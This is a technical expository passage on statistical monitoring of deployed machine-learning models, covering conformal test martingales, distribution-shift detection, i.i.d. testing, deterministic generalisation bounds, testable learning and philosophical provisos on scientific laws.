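The choice of λ doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, but it strongly affects how quickly the operator detects a violation. Suppose the limit ε is 10% and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With λ = 2, each mistake multiplies the stake by 2.8 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate rises to 30%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 20 cases. If it rises only to 15%, the stake typically shrinks, because the bets are too large for an error rate so close to the limit. With λ = 0.5, the operator typically detects an error rate of 15% after about 250 cases, but takes about 40 cases to detect a rate of 30%. Practical methods therefore adjust λ using past results.

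Adaptive conformal inference adds up similar differences between losses and a target, but uses them to adjust the next interval instead of raising an alarm. Timans and colleagues keep a separate stake for each candidate setting of a model, such as the cut-off for flagging an input as an outlier, and discard a setting when its stake crosses the threshold. The guarantee applies to each setting separately, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting looks best. The method also requires a bounded loss and the true label after each decision.

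### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale tracks the capital of a gambler who bets against exchangeability. Because it tests exchangeability directly, it needs no limit on the risk. The operator repeats four steps for each new case.

1. Compute a score for the case, such as the size of the model's prediction error.
2. Rank the score among all scores so far, including itself, and turn the rank into a conformal p-value. This is the share of scores that are larger than the new one, plus a random fraction of the share that are equal to it.
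3. Multiply the stake by b(p), where b is a betting function chosen beforehand or from earlier p-values.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake has reached 1/α.

As in conformal prediction, exchangeability makes every rank equally likely, so the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The p-values are also independent, because the rank of the newest score gives no information about the order of the earlier ones. A bet is fair if b(p) averages 1 over this range. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of a false alarm to α.

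The function b(p) = 0.5·p^(−0.5) meets this condition and pays out when p is small.

| p-value | Stake multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise a stake of 1 to 25, which is above the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05. One p-value of 0.01 followed by five of 0.5 leaves a stake of 0.88, so a few ordinary cases cancel the gain from a single strange one.

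This bet loses money if the scores become unusually small, so many methods use b(p) = 1 + η(p − 0.5) and choose the sign of η from earlier p-values. *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, from the documentation of the MAPIE software library, describes two strategies. The "jumper" strategy doesn't need to estimate the distribution of the p-values, but it reacts mainly when they shift in one direction. The "plug-in" strategy estimates their distribution and can detect more kinds of change, but it needs a warm-up period.

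The score determines which changes the operator can detect. A score based on prediction errors can detect a concept shift, but requires labels. A score based only on inputs, like a two-sample test on inputs, misses any concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged. Vovk's *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) uses one stake to detect changes in how common each label is and another to detect changes among cases with the same label. If the two use independent random numbers, their product is also a valid stake against exchangeability.

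*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) recommends using such martingales to decide when to retrain a model. But an alarm shows only that the data are probably not exchangeable, and the model may still be as accurate as before.

### Shifted data in the reference pool

In the standard method, every new case joins the pool that later cases are compared with. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 old scores, and after a shift every new score is larger than all the old ones. The first new p-value is below 0.001. After 1,000 shifted cases, the next score is still larger than all the old ones but can have any rank among the new ones, so its p-value can be anywhere up to about 0.5. A shift this large would be detected long before then, but a weak shift that takes hundreds of cases to detect may begin to look normal first. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal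 Test Martingales*, call this test-time contamination and point out that the standard method has no general guarantee of ever detecting a shift.

Comparing all new cases with a fixed reference set is an obvious remedy, but the p-values are then no longer independent, because they share the chance errors of one sample. If the median score of the reference set is slightly too high, more than half of all future scores will fall below it, even if nothing changes. A betting strategy that learns from the past will exploit this and eventually raise a false alarm. In a simulation by Shaer and colleagues, the simple version with a fixed reference set raised too many false alarms, especially when the set was small.

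Their conditional martingale charges a fee for each bet to cover this sampling error. Let p now be the share of reference scores that are no larger than the new one. The stake is multiplied by

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|·m, with m = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the size of the reference set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reference set misjudges no percentile by more than m. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, m is 0.043, so the stake can grow systematically only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than that.

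The false-alarm guarantee of α holds only if the reference set is not one of the unlucky ones. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives an upper bound of α + (1 − α)δ on the probability of ever raising a false alarm when unlucky sets are included. If α and δ are both 5%, this bound is 9.75%.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the fee by calculating the dependence exactly. A reference set of n scores leaves n + 1 gaps into which a new score can fall. If N of the first t − 1 new scores fell into a particular gap and nothing has changed, the next one falls there with probability

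(1 + N) / (n + t).

With 99 reference scores, the first new score has a 1% chance of falling into the top gap. If three of the first ten new scores fall there, the eleventh has a 4/110 chance, or 3.6%, because the top gap is probably wider than it seemed. Bets at these odds are fair, so the 5% limit covers all reference sets together.

Kuang and Xia compared the methods on CIFAR-10 photographs that a program had severely corrupted in 15 ways. The score was the entropy of a network's predicted probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure. The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed to raise an alarm in 80% of trials.

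| Method | 20 reference images | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact odds, betting on higher or lower scores | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Exact odds, two kinds of bet | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Standard martingale, growing pool | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Conditional martingale with fee | More than 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

These small reference sets put the conditional martingale at a disadvantage. With 20 images and δ = 0.05, the penalty would require an average p-value more than 0.30 away from 0.5. Shaer and colleagues claim an advantage over the standard method only for sets of reasonable size, for example above 500. With 1,000 reference scores and simulated shifts in the average, the first method in the table still needed 10% to 23% fewer cases than the conditional martingale.

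A bet on higher or lower scores can miss a shift completely if the scores spread out around the same centre, because as many move down as up and the gains and losses cancel. In a simulation where the standard deviation rose by half, all three methods that bet only on direction detected almost nothing in 1,000 cases, while a bet on the distance from the middle detected the shift almost every time. The method in the second row of the table divides the stake equally between both kinds of bet, so it ends with at least half of what the better bet alone would have produced.

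The size of the reference set also limits detection. An endless stream of new cases can reveal the new distribution completely, but the operator knows the old one only from the reference cases. Kuang and Xia prove a limit for every method with a 5% false-alarm guarantee for all distributions. If the average of a normally distributed score shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, no such method can detect the shift with a probability above 38% using 20 reference scores, or above 91% using 100, however long it runs. They also prove that if the 5% guarantee had to hold for every individual reference set, whatever the distribution, no method could detect any shift with a probability above 5%.

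### Shifts after a long quiet period

Most experiments start the shift at or near the first case, but real models often work normally for months. During this time the bets typically lose money. With the bet 0.5·p^(−0.5), a typical case before the shift reduces the stake by 18%. After 100 such cases, it takes about 14 p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach 20, instead of the two needed at the start.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect for the conditional martingale with 1,000 reference scores and a shift of one standard deviation. The median delay was 24 cases when the shift came immediately, and 216 when it came after 4,000 cases without a shift. Their own method divides the initial stake among an endless series of bettors, one for each case, who keep their share in cash until their turn. The bettor who starts just after the shift has lost nothing but has only a small share, about 0.0000025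 of the initial stake for a shift after 4,000 cases. Even so, the new method detected 90% of those shifts within 72 cases, while the conditional martingale needed 245. On corrupted ImageNet photographs that followed 8,000 clean ones, again with 1,000 reference scores, the median delay was 51 images for the new method and 245 for the conditional martingale.

If the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below α, the worst-case detection delay grows at least logarithmically with the length of the quiet period before the change, even for an operator who knows both distributions exactly. An operator who instead accepts a guarantee on the average time to a false alarm avoids this growth in delay, but will eventually get a false alarm.

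In these experiments, fewer than 5% of runs had a false alarm for every method except the standard martingale on ImageNet with 4,000 reference images, where 10% did. For each length of the quiet period, the 150 runs combined 15 kinds of corruption with only ten random seeds, so one unlucky sequence of clean images could account for the 10% rate.

### Adapting to harmless shifts

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, is designed to raise an alarm only when a model can't handle a change. It runs two martingales. The first uses only inputs, and the main one also uses labels. When the first grows large, WATCH starts to estimate importance weights and uses them to calculate the main martingale's p-values. If the estimated weights are right and the shift is a pure covariate shift, the weighted p-values are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the main martingale does not grow.

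The pair of martingales also helps to find the cause. If only the input martingale grows, the model can handle the shift. If both grow, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main martingale grows, the likely cause is a concept shift. In data on medical expenses, a change in who was surveyed raised the coverage of standard prediction intervals above its 90% target. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not.

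Prinster and colleagues compared the average time their method took to detect harmful concept shifts with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking, which they used to monitor how often prediction intervals missed the true value. Both methods had a false-alarm probability of at most 1%.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Tracking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 cases | 537 cases |
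| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The martingale uses the size of each error, while risk tracking uses only whether the interval missed, which probably explains part of the difference. Most of the difference disappeared under the weaker requirement of an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms, with delays of 102, 156 and 143 cases for the martingale and 111, 154 and 193 for risk tracking. An alarm from risk tracking is more useful, because it shows that the miss rate has risen.

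In the paper's first four versions, the theorem behind WATCH stated that the weighted p-values are independent. This holds only if each new case is independent of the order of the earlier ones, given their values. The fifth version adds this condition and a counterexample with three observations. It also says that the experiments are unaffected, because the condition holds in the setting tested. However, for efficiency, WATCH stops adding cases to its reference pool once it begins to adapt. The p-values then share a fixed reference set, which creates the dependence that the conditional martingale was designed to correct.

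### Testing a stored dataset

All these methods monitor a stream of cases. A developer may also want to check a complete dataset, for example before using it to calculate a bound. Older tests mostly look for one kind of violation, such as a sudden jump or a correlation between neighbours. *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (Li, Mueller and Yao, 2025) presents a test that does not require the developer to choose a kind of violation and that works for any data with a measure of similarity between pairs, including images.

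If the data are i.i.d., examples that are close together in the file should be about as similar as examples that are far apart. For every distance k, the test adds up the similarities of all pairs at most k places apart and compares the sum with what the average similarity of all pairs would predict. The test statistic is the largest discrepancy over all k, scaled by the size of the dataset. To set the rejection threshold, the program estimates how much each example contributes, then repeatedly multiplies these contributions by random numbers and recalculates the statistic. It rejects the i.i.d. hypothesis at the 5% level if the real value exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. Unlike Ville's inequality, this method controls the false-alarm rate only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows.

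The test depends on the order of the file, so it cannot detect drift over time if someone has shuffled the data. The coin flip copied 10,000 times also passes, even though the copies are completely dependent, because all its pairs are equally similar and the statistic is therefore exactly zero.

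## Can the conditions be verified, or done without?

A monitor that raises no alarm does not show that the conditions hold. Raginsky and Recht go further, claiming that nobody can verify i.i.d. sampling from a fixed unknown distribution "even in principle". They object that people still use such distributions to explain results, calling new data "out of distribution" when a model does badly on it and crediting the model with "domain adaptation" when it does well on equally unfamiliar data. They give no proof that verification is impossible, and the claim needs some qualification.

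### What a finite record can show

Suppose a model makes five mistakes on 20 test cases, all of them on the last five. If the cases are exchangeable, the mistakes are equally likely to fall on any of the 15,504 possible sets of five cases. A tester who decided beforehand to look for late mistakes therefore has strong evidence against exchangeability, and so against i.i.d. sampling.

However, any other arrangement of five mistakes is equally improbable. Late mistakes count as evidence only because we would expect them from a model that has become worse. A test for late mistakes will not detect that a model fails on every fourth case.

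Some departures from i.i.d. sampling are undetectable by any test. Suppose someone picks a coin at random from a bag of differently biased coins and flips it 10,000 times. The flips are exchangeable but not independent, because early flips give evidence about the coin's bias and so about later flips. Yet for any given coin, the flips are i.i.d., so a test that wrongly rejects i.i.d. sampling at most 5% of the time for every coin will also reject this sequence at most 5% of the time. A process could also produce 10,000 i.i.d. cases and then change, and data from those cases cannot rule this out.

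People can sometimes make a condition hold instead of testing it. A hospital that uses random numbers to draw records from its archive has good reason to trust the draws, because it knows how it made them. That reason doesn't extend to next year's patients. Raginsky and Recht are therefore right about future data, and about the many datasets that nobody sampled by design.

### Bounds without probability

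Adaptive conformal inference and regret bounds already do without a data distribution, but they apply to a series of predictions with feedback. Raginsky and Recht want a bound for one trained model f and one new dataset. Its general form is

L(S_out, f) ≤ L(S_in, f) + dissim(S_out, S_in).

L is the average loss, S_in is the old data and S_out is the new data. S_in and S_out are both finite datasets, so the bound contains no risk term and no δ. The last term measures how different the two datasets are.

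Their interpolation theorem, which goes back to work from the 1950s, makes this precise for models that fit the old data exactly. It uses a measure of a function's size, the norm ‖f‖. Let f_in be the smallest function that fits all the old examples, and f_all the smallest that fits the old and new examples together. If the loss is the squared error and the norm obeys the rules of ordinary geometry, then

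L(S_out, f_in) ≤ D² · (‖f_all‖² − ‖f_in‖²).

D measures how much the new inputs differ from the old ones. D² is the largest average squared value that a function of size 1 can have on the new inputs if it is zero on every old input. If the new inputs only repeat old ones, D is zero.

The proof uses the difference f_all − f_in, which is zero on the old inputs because both functions fit the old labels. On the new inputs it equals the error of f_in, because f_all fits the new labels. The average squared error is therefore at most D² · ‖f_all − f_in‖², by the definition of D. Since f_in is the smallest function that fits the old data, it is at right angles to f_all − f_in, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the result.

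Suppose a hospital predicts the length of a stay in days as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two readings, and measures a function's size by √(w₁² + w₂²). Its only old patient had readings (1, 0) and stayed 3 days. The smallest exact fit has weights (3, 0), so it predicts 2.4 days for a new patient with readings (0.8, 0.6). A function of size 1 that is zero for the old patient has weights (0, 1) or (0, −1), so D² is 0.6² = 0.36. If the new patient stays 3.6 days, f_all has weights (3, 2), and the bound is 0.36 × (13 − 9) = 1.44. The actual squared error is the same, (3.6 − 2.4)² = 1.44. Raginsky and Recht cite a proof that, for a broad family of functions, the bound always equals the squared error when there is a single new case.

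The hospital can calculate D as soon as it has the new patient's readings, but ‖f_all‖ depends on how long the patient stays. If the stay lasts 30 days, the bound rises to 762, which again equals the squared error. The theorem is true in both cases, but it limits the error in advance only if the hospital assumes that some function of modest size will fit both past and future patients. An exact fit must also exist, so no two patients can have identical readings but different stays. The unknown ‖f_all‖ has the same role as the joint error λ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, since both depend on labels from the new data.

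Raginsky and Recht use probability, including the i.i.d. condition, only at the end of their argument. If the examples are i.i.d., one function f* fits them all, and no input is longer than r, their theorem bounds the expected error on the next example by r² times the expected growth in ‖f_in‖² when that example is added to the data. The total growth over n such steps is at most ‖f*‖², so for at least one sample size up to n the expected error is at most r²‖f*‖²/n.

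They also give a bound for classifiers that anyone can compute from the data in hand. It applies to a flat boundary through the origin that separates two classes with the widest possible gap, as a support vector machine does. It limits the share of mistakes made when each of the n examples is left out in turn and classified by a boundary trained on the rest. If no example is farther than r from the origin or closer than g to the boundary trained on all n, that share is at most (r/g)²/n. For r = 1, g = 0.1 and n = 10,000, it is at most 1%, wherever the data came from. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had this result in 1974. Extending it to the next patient requires an assumption, but exchangeability is enough, as in conformal prediction.

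Some probabilistic arguments have no simple counterpart of this kind. Raginsky and Recht name PAC-Bayes bounds, which include the one for language-model judges, and bounds that use symmetry through Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a class can match labels chosen by coin flips. The standard proof of the Rademacher bounds randomly swaps examples between two samples, which is valid only if swapping does not change the probabilities. Raginsky and Recht have deterministic results for models that do not fit the old data exactly, but these need other conditions, mainly on the curvature of the loss near its minimum.

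The approach still needs an "inductive assumption" that future data will resemble past data. This assumption enters through the dissimilarity term.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to show that if users must supply an assumption about the future, no choice is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain them with the example of a person who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier mornings, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). The table counts the mistakes of two opposite rules in every possible history. Both rules predict T on the first morning.

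| History | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible rules makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three, two in three and three in one. For a given rule, the sequence of right and wrong answers determines the history, so each of the eight possible sequences occurs in exactly one history.

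If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average. Wolpert concluded from results like this that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal probabilities are themselves a strong assumption. Under that assumption, every morning is an independent flip of a fair coin, so the past carries no information about the future and learning is impossible.

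These mornings are i.i.d., but that condition alone doesn't guarantee a low error. Hoeffding's inequality still holds. A long enough test would measure an error near 50%, and the bound would put the risk near 50% too.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker lesson that any rule turning data alone into predictions must favour some histories over others, and that this preference, or inductive bias, needs a justification. But they point out that standard learning methods also take a class of models H as input, and the user expresses the bias by choosing H. A method should then do as well as possible relative to H.

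For example, suppose H contains 1,000 models and a developer picks the one with the lowest measured error on 10,000 i.i.d. examples. With probability at least 95% (δ = 0.05), every model's measured error is within 2.3 percentage points of its risk. The chosen model's measured error is no higher than that of the lowest-risk model in H, so its risk is at most 4.6 points above the lowest. Picking the model with the highest measured error has no such guarantee, although the two methods do equally well when averaged over all possible worlds.

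This explains how learning theory can give reasons to prefer one method to another despite the no-free-lunch theorems. It doesn't show that H contains a good model; the developer has to argue for that from knowledge of the subject. It also gives no evidence that the i.i.d. condition holds, and the 4.6 points depend on that condition.

### Is the i.i.d. assumption circular?

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, reject guarantees that rest on i.i.d. sampling. By their definition, a machine has learned only what it can derive from axioms, definitions and the record of its observations. No finite record implies i.i.d. sampling, so a proof that assumes it relies on an extra premise. They also call the proof circular if the target is a true probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow.

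Kim and Kang consider how a machine could count its errors when forecasting the chance of rain. A forecast is wrong if it differs from the true chance on that day. The machine observes only whether it rains, and either outcome is compatible with a chance of 30%, 50% or 90%. The i.i.d. assumption addresses this problem by treating the chance as the same every day. But they argue that a machine that does not yet know the true chances cannot tell which days have the same one.

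They are right that the record does not supply this premise, but "circular" is too strong. Suppose it rained on 300 of 1,000 days. If the days are i.i.d., Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of rain between 25.7% and 34.3% with 95% confidence. If it had rained on 700 days, the interval would be 65.7% to 74.3%. The assumption implies a single chance of rain, and the record gives its approximate value, so the conclusion is not already among the premises. The charge of circularity also doesn't extend to ordinary classification, where the developer has the correct labels for the test cases and can count mistakes directly.

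Kim and Kang give an example of learning without the i.i.d. assumption. They suppose a finite "ideal corpus" of everything that some community has said or written over a period. The corpus determines the probability of any sentence, so a machine that has all of it can derive that probability from it. They acknowledge that real machines have only a sample of the corpus, and that statistical theory guarantees an estimate from a sample when the sampling is i.i.d. The result also doesn't cover sentences that nobody has yet used. They accept that conventional bounds are valuable for working out how many examples a real machine needs.

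### Testable learning

Some learning algorithms also need the inputs to have a particular distribution, a condition that is easier to check. A common choice is the standard Gaussian, in which every feature is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, ask how a user can tell whether to trust such an algorithm on real data.

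The main example is the halfspace, a classifier with a flat boundary. If some labels are wrong, every known method for finding a nearly optimal halfspace takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, unless it makes assumptions about the inputs. Much faster algorithms exist for Gaussian inputs.

No finite sample can confirm that inputs are Gaussian. Someone could draw an enormous list of points from a Gaussian distribution and then produce data by picking from that list at random. The data would look Gaussian until points started to repeat, but their distribution would be at total variation distance 1 from the Gaussian, the maximum. For yes-or-no features, a test can check whether the distribution is uniform, but the number of examples it needs grows as 2^(m/2) for m features, and 2^(m/2) is about 10¹⁵ when m is 100.

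Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore test for a weaker condition, pairing the learner with a tester that accepts or rejects the data. Let OPT be the lowest risk of any halfspace, and ε the excess risk the user will tolerate. In *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) formulate two requirements for the pair.

- Soundness: for every distribution, the probability that the pair accepts and returns a classifier with a risk above OPT + ε is at most δ.
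- Completeness: if the data satisfy the assumption, the pair accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without completeness, a pair could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. Acceptance means that the classifier is probably close to the best halfspace, whatever the distribution. It does not prove that the inputs are Gaussian.

The tester calculates averages of products of a few features and compares them with the values they would have under a Gaussian. For example, a standard normal feature has an average of 0, its square has an average of 1 and its fourth power has an average of 3. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if enough of these averages are close to their Gaussian values, every halfspace has a low-degree polynomial that approximates it. Their learner fits a low-degree polynomial to the data. Data from the enormous list would pass this test, but the learner would also succeed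 on them.

A held-out test set cannot replace the tester. Suppose a user wants a classifier whose error is within one percentage point of the best halfspace's, and the algorithm returns one with a held-out error of 25%. The same figure could arise because the labels are so noisy that no halfspace has an error below 24%, or because the inputs were not Gaussian and the algorithm missed a nearly perfect halfspace. The held-out error does bound the classifier's risk, though, which is all that many users need.

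For a fixed ε, the running time of the pair is a power of the number of features. The exponent was roughly 1/ε⁴ at first, and a follow-up paper reduced it to roughly 1/ε², which matches the best algorithms that do no testing. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, so these results show what is possible in theory but are far from practical.

For richer classes, such as convex sets (regions without dents or holes), testing can take far longer than learning. Under the Gaussian assumption, a learner without a tester needs time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of features. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair needs time exponential in the number of features itself. Their proof again uses a long list of Gaussian points. After they remove a few points, a convex set can contain any selection of the rest and leave out the others. The labels a learner has seen then carry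 no information about the labels of points it has not seen, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, and the tester cannot distinguish the list from the Gaussian distribution without an enormous sample.

Diakonikolas and colleagues extend the method to an assumption about the labels called Massart noise, under which each label may be wrong with a probability that varies from input to input but stays below a fixed limit under one half. Their algorithm is the first of this kind for all halfspaces, as earlier work had covered those whose boundaries pass through the centre of the distribution. It trains a candidate with an existing method and then checks that no other halfspace would do much better. If the noise condition holds and the candidate is nearly optimal, most labels should match the candidate wherever another halfspace disagrees with it. The algorithm checks this in thin slices parallel to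 the candidate's boundary. It also checks that each slice contains about the expected number of examples and has the right averages. The exponent in its running time grows with a power of the logarithm of 1/ε, which is much slower than 1/ε².

Klivans and others have adapted testable learning to distribution shift. The learner gets labelled examples from an old hospital and unlabelled inputs from a new one. It must accept if the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, and when it accepts, its classifier should do well at the new one. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation still apply, so the guarantee also requires a small joint error λ.

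A developer may also want to know whether any halfspace fits the labels before training one. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tester that answers "Accept", "Reject" or, if the inputs do not have the expected Gaussian distribution, "Tantrum". With probability at least 3/4, the tester does not answer "Tantrum" on Gaussian inputs and gives no wrong "Accept" or "Reject" on any inputs. It can request the label of any input, and the number of requests grows as m^(2/3) for m features. A tester that works for every distribution without the "Tantrum" option needs a number of requests roughly proportional to m.

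The method calculates the distance from an input to the supposed boundary in two ways. One is to measure how often noisy copies of the input get the same label and apply Φ⁻¹ to that fraction, which is the formula for the certified radius in randomised smoothing. The two distances agree for a halfspace, so a large average difference between them is evidence against a halfspace.

Chen and colleagues also show how fragile a tester can be if it relies on the Gaussian assumption without checking it. If the inputs are exactly standard Gaussian, roughly √m labelled examples are enough, where m is the number of features. If the variance in some directions may exceed 1 by any fixed percentage, however small, the number needed grows at least as fast as m^(2/3). For a million features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number rises from 1,000 to at least 10,000.

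All these results concern simple classes, such as halfspaces and their intersections, not large neural networks. They also assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. The programs check the shape of that distribution but not whether it exists.

### When a monitor's own conditions fail

Monitors for deployed models also depend on conditions. A conformal test martingale, which measures evidence against exchangeability, limits false alarms only if the scores stay exchangeable until something goes wrong. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this condition fails in a common kind of forecasting.

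The models in this study forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, and issue a new forecast at every step. A small program called an adapter corrects the forecasts as the true values arrive, and a test martingale monitors the same errors the adapter learns from. Each score combines the errors of one forecast over all 96 values. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of these values, so one unusual value affects 96 scores. Even if the random errors in the individual values are independent, neighbouring scores have a correlation of 95/96.

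To isolate the effect of this overlap, Han and colleagues simulated data in which nothing changed. They ran each version 60 times for 20,000 steps, with a threshold that should give at most three false alarms on average. The ranges in the table come from using different random numbers to break ties.

| How the scores were calculated | Separate values for each forecast | Overlapping values |
|---|---|---|
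| With the true parameters | 2 to 3 of 60 runs had an alarm | 58 to 59 |
| With an adapter that was still learning | 1 to 2 | 54 to 55 |

So the overlap alone caused a false alarm in almost every run. It would also undermine the risk monitor of Timans and colleagues, which tests the hypothesis that each case's expected loss, given the past, stays below a limit. After a few bad values, the next 96-value score is likely to be high because it shares most of its values with the previous score.

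One remedy is to use only every 96th score, so that no two scores share a data value. This restores the guarantee if the scores come from the true parameters, but with hourly data the monitor gets only one score every four days. If an adapter is learning at the same time, the remedy makes alarms rarer but does not restore the guarantee.

An adapter can also cause alarms without any overlap. In another simulation with no drift, the adapter started with a poor estimate of the noise in the data. As the estimate improved, the average score climbed from 90 to 96, and the monitor treated this as a shift. Every version that learned the noise level from the standard starting point raised an alarm in all 60 runs, while those that kept the estimate fixed each raised an alarm in only one to three runs.

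On five public datasets, with three published forecasting models, the martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs. These may not all be false alarms, because real weather and traffic change. The martingale also raised an alarm in all 45 runs on the errors of the original models, without an adapter, so learning was not the only cause.

Adaptation can also hide a lasting change in the data. When Han and colleagues introduced such a change, the adapter adjusted to it within 96 steps, and its errors no longer showed the change clearly. A detector that monitored the original model's errors found the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, with no alarms on unchanged data. The same detector found it in none of the 45 runs when it monitored the adapter's errors.

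False alarms are harmful if they trigger an automatic response. In tests where the adapter received the true values immediately, its forecasts went badly wrong in 60 of 450 runs with the full response to alarms, but in only one run when the response didn't reset the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty. When the true values arrived after a realistic delay, this happened in two runs with the reset and three without it, so the benefit of removing the reset depended on how soon the true values arrived.

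A developer could check the scores for correlation before relying on a monitor, but the result would be hard to interpret. In one simulation where the adapter started with the correct noise level, a standard test found correlation in 58 of 60 runs. The correlation invalidated the guarantee in those runs, but the monitor raised false alarms in only two runs.

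## How do these conditions resemble the provisos of scientific laws?

Every method of checking a guarantee's conditions has turned out to need further conditions. Philosophers of science have found a similar difficulty with the laws of nature. A prediction made from a law and a description of the situation also depends on nothing else interfering.

### The magnet example

In *Provisoes* (1988), Hempel examined the view that scientists deduce predictions from a theory as mathematicians deduce theorems from axioms. His example applies a simple theory of magnetism in three steps.

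1. Iron filings cling to a metal bar, so the bar is a magnet.
2. If someone breaks the bar in two, both pieces are magnets, and their poles attract or repel each other.
3. If someone hangs the pieces close together at the same height on long threads, they will turn until they lie in a straight line.

None of these steps is strictly valid, because the theory does not exclude cases in which they fail. The filings could be sticking to glue on a lead bar. A magnet that breaks at a high temperature can lose its magnetism. A strong external magnetic field would turn the hanging pieces parallel to each other, and a draught could also move them.

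Hempel defined "provisoes" as "essential, but generally unstated, presuppositions of theoretical inferences". A proviso is the assumption, made in one application of a theory, that the description of the case leaves out nothing that affects the outcome. This assumption can be false even when the description uses all the available evidence. Before 1846, astronomers calculated the orbit of Uranus from the pull of the sun and all the planets they knew. Their predictions were wrong because Neptune, not yet discovered, was also pulling on it.

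If predictions depend on provisos, a theory and a set of observations do not logically imply any further observation, so a failed prediction doesn't refute the theory. Philosophers already knew that scientists test a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, any of which could explain a failed prediction. Hempel makes the stronger claim that even with a comprehensive set of hypotheses, the prediction still depends on a proviso.

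He saw the same problem for people who regard theories as mere calculating devices for predicting new observations from old ones. The device would need instructions for when to use it, and these would have to mention things like magnetic fields, which belong to the theory rather than the observations.

### False or empty

Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, turned this into a dilemma about the laws themselves. His main example is the law of thermal expansion. If a metal bar of length L₀ becomes warmer by ΔT, its length changes by

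ΔL = k · L₀ · ΔT,

where k is a constant for the metal. For steel, k is about 0.000012 per degree Celsius, so a bar 2 metres long should grow by 1.2 millimetres if it becomes 50 degrees warmer. It may not do so if someone is hammering on one end. Taken literally, the law is false.

A physicist could add the condition "if nobody is hammering on the end", but a rigid casing or any number of other obstacles would also stop the bar from expanding normally. The condition would also exclude harmless blows, such as a soft tap that only pushes the bar along a smooth surface. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, reports that some writers think an exact statement of such a regularity would have to be infinitely long. A shorter condition is "unless something interferes". But if anything that makes the formula fail counts as interference, the law becomes true but empty, because it means only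 that the formula holds except when it doesn't.

Lange answers that scientists who use the law agree, in nearly every actual case, on whether something is interfering, and that this agreement gives the clause its content. Following Wittgenstein, he adds that no rule can contain complete instructions for its own use, because people have to interpret those instructions too, so the law of thermal expansion is no worse off than any other rule. He contrasts scientists with a person who claims to be able to run a mile in four minutes but adds a new exception after each failure, such as "except on this track". That person has not committed to anything, whereas scientists agree on what a law predicts before they test it.

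This solution requires giving up the view that a law describes a regularity in nature. Whether a blow on the bar counts as interference depends on how accurate the prediction has to be. A blow that shortens the bar by a hundredth of a millimetre may not matter to a bridge builder, who can properly use the formula even though it does not give the bar's length exactly. Lange concludes that a law is a norm that specifies which claims people ought to use to justify which predictions.

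### Strict laws and conditional applications

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, reply that the fundamental laws of physics need no such clause. Newton's second law relates a body's acceleration to the total force on it, without exceptions. Someone who calculates a planet's orbit from gravity alone also assumes that all other forces are negligible. If the planet carries a large electric charge, that assumption is false and the prediction may fail, but the law still holds. Earman and Roberts therefore read Hempel's provisos as conditions for applying a theory, whereas Lange's are qualifications without which a supposed law would be false. They claim only that the fundamental laws of current physics, if true, are true without qualification.

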